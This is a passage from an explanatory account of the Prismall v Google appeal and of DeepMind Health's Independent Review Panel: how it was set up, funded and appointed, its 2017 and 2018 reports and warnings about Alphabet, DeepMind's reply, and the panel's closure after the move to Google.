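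On 11 December 2024, in *Prismall -v- Google UK Limited and another* (2024), three Court of Appeal judges upheld Williams's dismissal of the claim. According to Morrison Foerster's *All Class, No Action*, the judges held that not every member of the group had a realistic prospect of showing a reasonable expectation of privacy in their records, or an intrusion serious enough to count. Individual patients might still have been able to show these things, but Prismall had to show them for all 1.6 million at once.

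Lawyers disagreed about how much the appeal ruling added. Panopticon's *Prismall in the Court of Appeal* (2024) said the ruling basically confirmed the High Court's decision without taking the law further. Pitt-Payne and Kosmin (2024) expected it to have significant consequences for future mass claims. The judges said that a representative claim for misuse of private information would always be "very difficult to bring".

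A group claim over the move to Google would face the same difficulty. An individual patient could still sue over their own records, but would have to show misuse of those records, not just a broken public promise.

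## The Independent Review Panel: its powers, its warnings and its end

Patients could not enforce the promise about Google, but DeepMind had appointed outsiders to watch how it behaved. It announced an Independent Review Panel of nine experts when it launched DeepMind Health in February 2016. The panel published two annual reports, and in the second, in June 2018, it asked whether DeepMind Health could keep its promises if its parent company, Alphabet, told it to break them. Five months later DeepMind announced the move to Google, and the panel's work ended.

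### How the panel worked

Mustafa Suleyman picked the members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel himself. He wrote in the panel's first annual report (2017) that he wanted people with relevant expertise who "could be angry and critical". None had worked with him before. They included Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, the kidney specialist Donal O'Donoghue and Julian Huppert, a former MP whom the members elected as chair.

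The members were unpaid, "as a marker of independence". They signed a short pledge but no non-disclosure agreements, which Suleyman admitted had taken some explaining to DeepMind's lawyers. They could talk to the press, set their own agenda and hire outside experts without asking DeepMind. The company gave them £50,000 a year for this and for a small secretariat. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to raise the budget. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report. According to the Science Media Centre, which hosted briefings on their work, they met four times a year.

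It is not clear exactly when DeepMind recruited the nine reviewers. DeepMind (2017) wrote that it had invited them "long before any regulatory or media criticism", but the Science Media Centre dated the request to June 2016, after *New Scientist* had revealed how many patient records DeepMind held. DeepMind had announced the panel before that article, so Research Professional News was wrong to describe the panel as a response to concerns about the Royal Free project. The members may still have joined only after the criticism started.

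The panel could investigate and publish almost anything, but its recommendations did not bind DeepMind. It had no say in who owned or ran DeepMind Health, and it did not exist separately from the company that paid for it. It also had no role in reviewing what the hospitals did, which was a serious gap because they were the data controllers. The panel could question DeepMind about Google, but it could not question the NHS trusts that would later have to approve Google as their new data processor.

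After a year, the members concluded that unpaid work was unsustainable, especially for those without an employer willing to donate their time. They considered asking a charitable foundation to pay them, which would have been more independent, but thought people might wonder why anyone would want to save DeepMind money. They preferred a modest honorarium from DeepMind, which they wrote would need to come with fixed terms and "more independent appointment". DeepMind Health agreed in its formal reply, *Independent Reviewers*, to £6,157 a year, the standard rate for a non-executive director of an NHS trust.

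Appointments to the panel did not become much more independent. In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) set out a process in which its chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members, but Suleyman, as DeepMind's head of applied AI, would make the final decision. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society had suggested an open application process instead, in comments collected by the Science Media Centre.

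The members also agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, so that the company could respond. DeepMind could not block publication, and it is common to let the subject of a report reply. Still, the panel had begun unpaid and free to speak at any time, and DeepMind would now pay its members and receive this notice.

### The 2017 report and its critics

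The first report came out on 5 July 2017, two days after the ICO ruled against the Royal Free. The panel had expected the regulators to finish earlier and did not want to prejudice their work, so it limited itself to DeepMind's legal position. It had commissioned an opinion from Peter Wainman, a technology lawyer at Mills & Reeve, and DeepMind let his firm see the unredacted contracts. Wainman concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor. He found no evidence that it had broken its agreements with the Royal Free or breached confidence.

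On that basis, the panel treated any legal problem with using patients' records for testing as a matter for the Royal Free and declined to comment further, but it criticised the original 2015 agreement as unclear.

The rest of the report was mostly favourable. The security firm First Base Technologies tested the app and its servers, visited the data centre and found eleven vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one of medium. Specialists in kidney disease, eye disease and cancer saw promise in DeepMind's projects but thought the company had sometimes underestimated how hard they would be to introduce. The panel was more worried about how little DeepMind had done to explain to the public its links with Google. Wainman made a similar point, although he noted that combining the data with Google's would have breached the contracts.

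Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, thanked the panel and promised changes. In its formal reply, the company responded to each recommendation and accepted most of them. It promised to publish all its future NHS contracts, work through the security findings and put clearer information on its website. It also planned meetings with patients in London and Manchester, of up to 30 participants each.

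medConfidential thought the panel had let DeepMind off. Its coordinator, Phil Booth, said the reviewers had managed not to criticise the company by avoiding "all the things where DeepMind did anything wrong". The group also mocked the panel's call for a new way to test software without compromising confidential records. Such methods already existed, it pointed out, and the supplier of the Royal Free's own records system offered one. DeepMind just hadn't used them.

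Some of this criticism was unfair. medConfidential wrote that DeepMind remained in breach of privacy law, but the ICO's finding was against the Royal Free, and the regulator agreed with Wainman that DeepMind was a processor. The complaint about what the panel left out is much stronger. The reviewers had said that DeepMind should meet a higher standard than the law required because of its connection with Google, but they applied only the legal minimum to the most important question they faced, which was why DeepMind had accepted 1.6 million people's records to test a kidney app. They could have asked this whether or not the hospital was legally responsible.

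There was also some doubt about how well the panel's members understood DeepMind's work. After the press briefing, a company representative contacted a reporter to say that one reviewer, Eileen Burbidge, may have been "misspeaking" about artificial intelligence and that Streams did not use any. Quartz's *even the experts probing deepmind arent clear how it uses health data* took this as a sign that a year of investigation had not settled a basic question. The panel's written report had described Streams correctly, so this may have been only one person's slip.

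Others were more impressed. Nicola Perrin, head of Understanding Patient Data, a group that works on public trust in the use of health records, said the panel had "not been afraid to ask critical questions". She looked forward to its next subject, DeepMind's business model.

### The warnings of June 2018

For its second report, the panel drew up 12 principles for DeepMind Health and any other healthcare technology company, because it wanted to do more than react to controversies. DeepMind agreed to assess itself against the principles every year.

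Under the principles, a company should protect patients' privacy, keep their data secure, involve patients and clinicians in its work, and make sure that those who supplied the data benefit from it. Its products should be safe and useful, with evidence to support any claims about them. The company should obey the spirit as well as the letter of the law, be open about its contracts, avoid excessive profits from the public sector and encourage competition. It should also follow good employment practices and let staff raise concerns without fear.

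None of the 12 principles required a company to stay independent of its owner or to ensure that its promises would still hold after a takeover. The panel raised those problems in a separate chapter on the business model.

DeepMind was providing Streams almost free and had not explained how it would eventually make money. The panel considered whether it might use its NHS experience to earn money abroad, build its brand, or steer hospitals towards other Google services such as cloud storage, or whether it might even be acting out of altruism. The members saw no sign that it planned to sell patient data or use them for advertising, and the contracts restricted what it could do. But they warned that people would suspect a hidden agenda as long as the company said nothing.

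The panel then asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet instructed it to "do something which it has promised not to do today", and how much a new chief executive could change if the current managers left. It acknowledged that the law would still apply, but much of what it had been reviewing was DeepMind's claim to behave better than the law required, which an owner could stop it from doing. The panel advised DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from both Alphabet and DeepMind so that its commitments would have "enduring force".

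The panel had a current example of how uncertain those commitments were. DeepMind still promised on its website that data would never be connected to Google accounts or services, but DeepMind Health was working on a breast cancer project that stored its data in a Google cloud service. The project began in November 2017 with a Cancer Research UK centre at Imperial College London and used machine learning to look for tumours in mammograms, initially from about 7,500 women. Google's own health AI researchers were also partners.

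The panel wrote that some people might think DeepMind was already breaking its promise. It did not accuse the company of doing so, and it regarded Google's cloud as highly secure. The mammograms also posed much less risk to privacy than the Streams records, because the database supplied them without anything that could identify the women. But the promise on the website made no exception for anonymised data or cloud storage. The panel asked DeepMind to explain in simple language what "never be connected" meant.

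The panel was right to ask this in June 2018, fifteen months before the Royal Free announced that Streams, with its identifiable records, would move to Google's cloud. If DeepMind had answered, patients would have known whether it thought its promise allowed the move.

The chapter ended with three recommendations. DeepMind Health should be open about its business model. It should specify how it would work with other parts of Alphabet and what data it could ever transfer to them. And it should look for ways to ensure that people could rely on its public commitments, "even where they are not legally binding", if its leaders changed or its owners decided otherwise. The panel did not suggest how to do this, which would have been difficult because a subsidiary has few ways to restrain its parent company.

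### DeepMind's reply

DeepMind replied on the day the report came out. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) wrote that the panel's "robust challenges make us better" and listed five areas for further work. The table compares his reply with the panel's recommendations.

| What the panel recommended | What DeepMind replied |
|---|---|
| Be open about the business model | It was still developing one and would share its ideas later; it wanted hospitals' costs to depend partly on the benefits |
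| Specify how it would work with the rest of Alphabet and what data could go there | No direct answer; it would make the legal frameworks for its NHS work clearer and keep publishing its contracts |
| Make public commitments survive a change of leaders or a decision by the owners | No answer |
| Test Streams with a wider range of staff and in more worst-case situations | It would expand its testing groups of clinicians and patients |
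| Work with safety experts to manage the risks of changes to Streams | No specific answer |
| Set a clear purpose and plan for public engagement, and recruit a more diverse group of patients | It would continue its engagement work and address diversity and accessibility |

King also said that DeepMind had appointed a full-time manager to oversee its use of data and was still building Verifiable Data Audit, a system that would log every use of patient records and prevent anyone from altering the log afterwards.

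He did not mention Google or Alphabet in the reply. He repeated that the hospitals were in full control of the data and that DeepMind was "legally and contractually bound" to follow their instructions. This was true, but the panel had already accepted it and had asked about the promises that the law did not enforce.

King promised that DeepMind would keep publishing its agreements with NHS trusts so that people could scrutinise them, but his promise did not bind Google, which kept its own agreements private.

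### The closure

Huppert stepped down as chair with the June report because the members had set themselves a term limit. Three new reviewers had just joined: the barrister David Lock, Maxine Mackintosh of the network One HealthTech, and Jeremy Taylor of National Voices, a coalition of health charities. They had served only a few months when DeepMind announced the move to Google.

The company explained that the panel had been "a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity". A spokesperson told the *Financial Times*, in the article that BIIA reposted, that the unit was now joining a global effort, so the panel was "unlikely to be the right structure in the future". Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reported that DeepMind would scrap the panel, at least in its current form.

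This was a reason to change the panel, but not much of a reason to close it. Its members had written their principles to apply anywhere in the world, and Google could have added experts from other countries. All the hospitals that had signed up for Streams were in England, so the work the panel had been scrutinising continued there. But the move did make the panel's main advice pointless, because DeepMind Health could not entrench its separation from Alphabet once it was part of Google.

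In April 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported in *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements* that there had been persistent disagreements over the panel's effectiveness, citing people familiar with the matter. The disputes concerned its access to information, authority and independence, and members had felt blindsided.

Huppert, by contrast, wrote in the 2017 report that the panel's members had "almost unfettered access" and that DeepMind had been very open with them. A year later he called the access "broad" and the arrangement "very unusual and brave" for a commercial company. He also defended the move to Google when DeepMind announced it.

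The two accounts can be reconciled. The move to Google was a decision about the whole corporate group, and DeepMind could show the panel every contract and server it had without telling it what Google's executives were planning. The complaint that the panel lacked authority is the best supported, since DeepMind did not answer the panel's most important recommendation of 2018 and faced no consequences. The complaint that the panel lacked independence also fits the published rules on pay and appointments. The complaint that it lacked access has less support, at least for DeepMind Health's own work, because the panel's experts had seen a great deal of it.

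DeepMind also lost its autonomy in 2023, when Google merged its AI research divisions into a single unit, Google DeepMind. medConfidential quotes Suleyman as saying that "in a way DeepMind was never independent".

A planned "lessons learned" report on the panel does not seem to have appeared, and Google does not seem to have created a successor panel. medConfidential's chronology, which runs to 2023, lists neither, but it is incomplete and also omits the panel's 2018 report. DeepMind Health had a separate Health Advisory Board, whose four members included the surgeon Ara Darzi and the former NHS chief executive David Nicholson. DeepMind set up the board to advise on clinical matters, and it was no substitute for a panel with a duty to report to the public. That left outside scrutiny of Streams mainly to the hospitals and the ICO. The ICO told Silicon UK that it expected the measures from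 its audits to stay in place.
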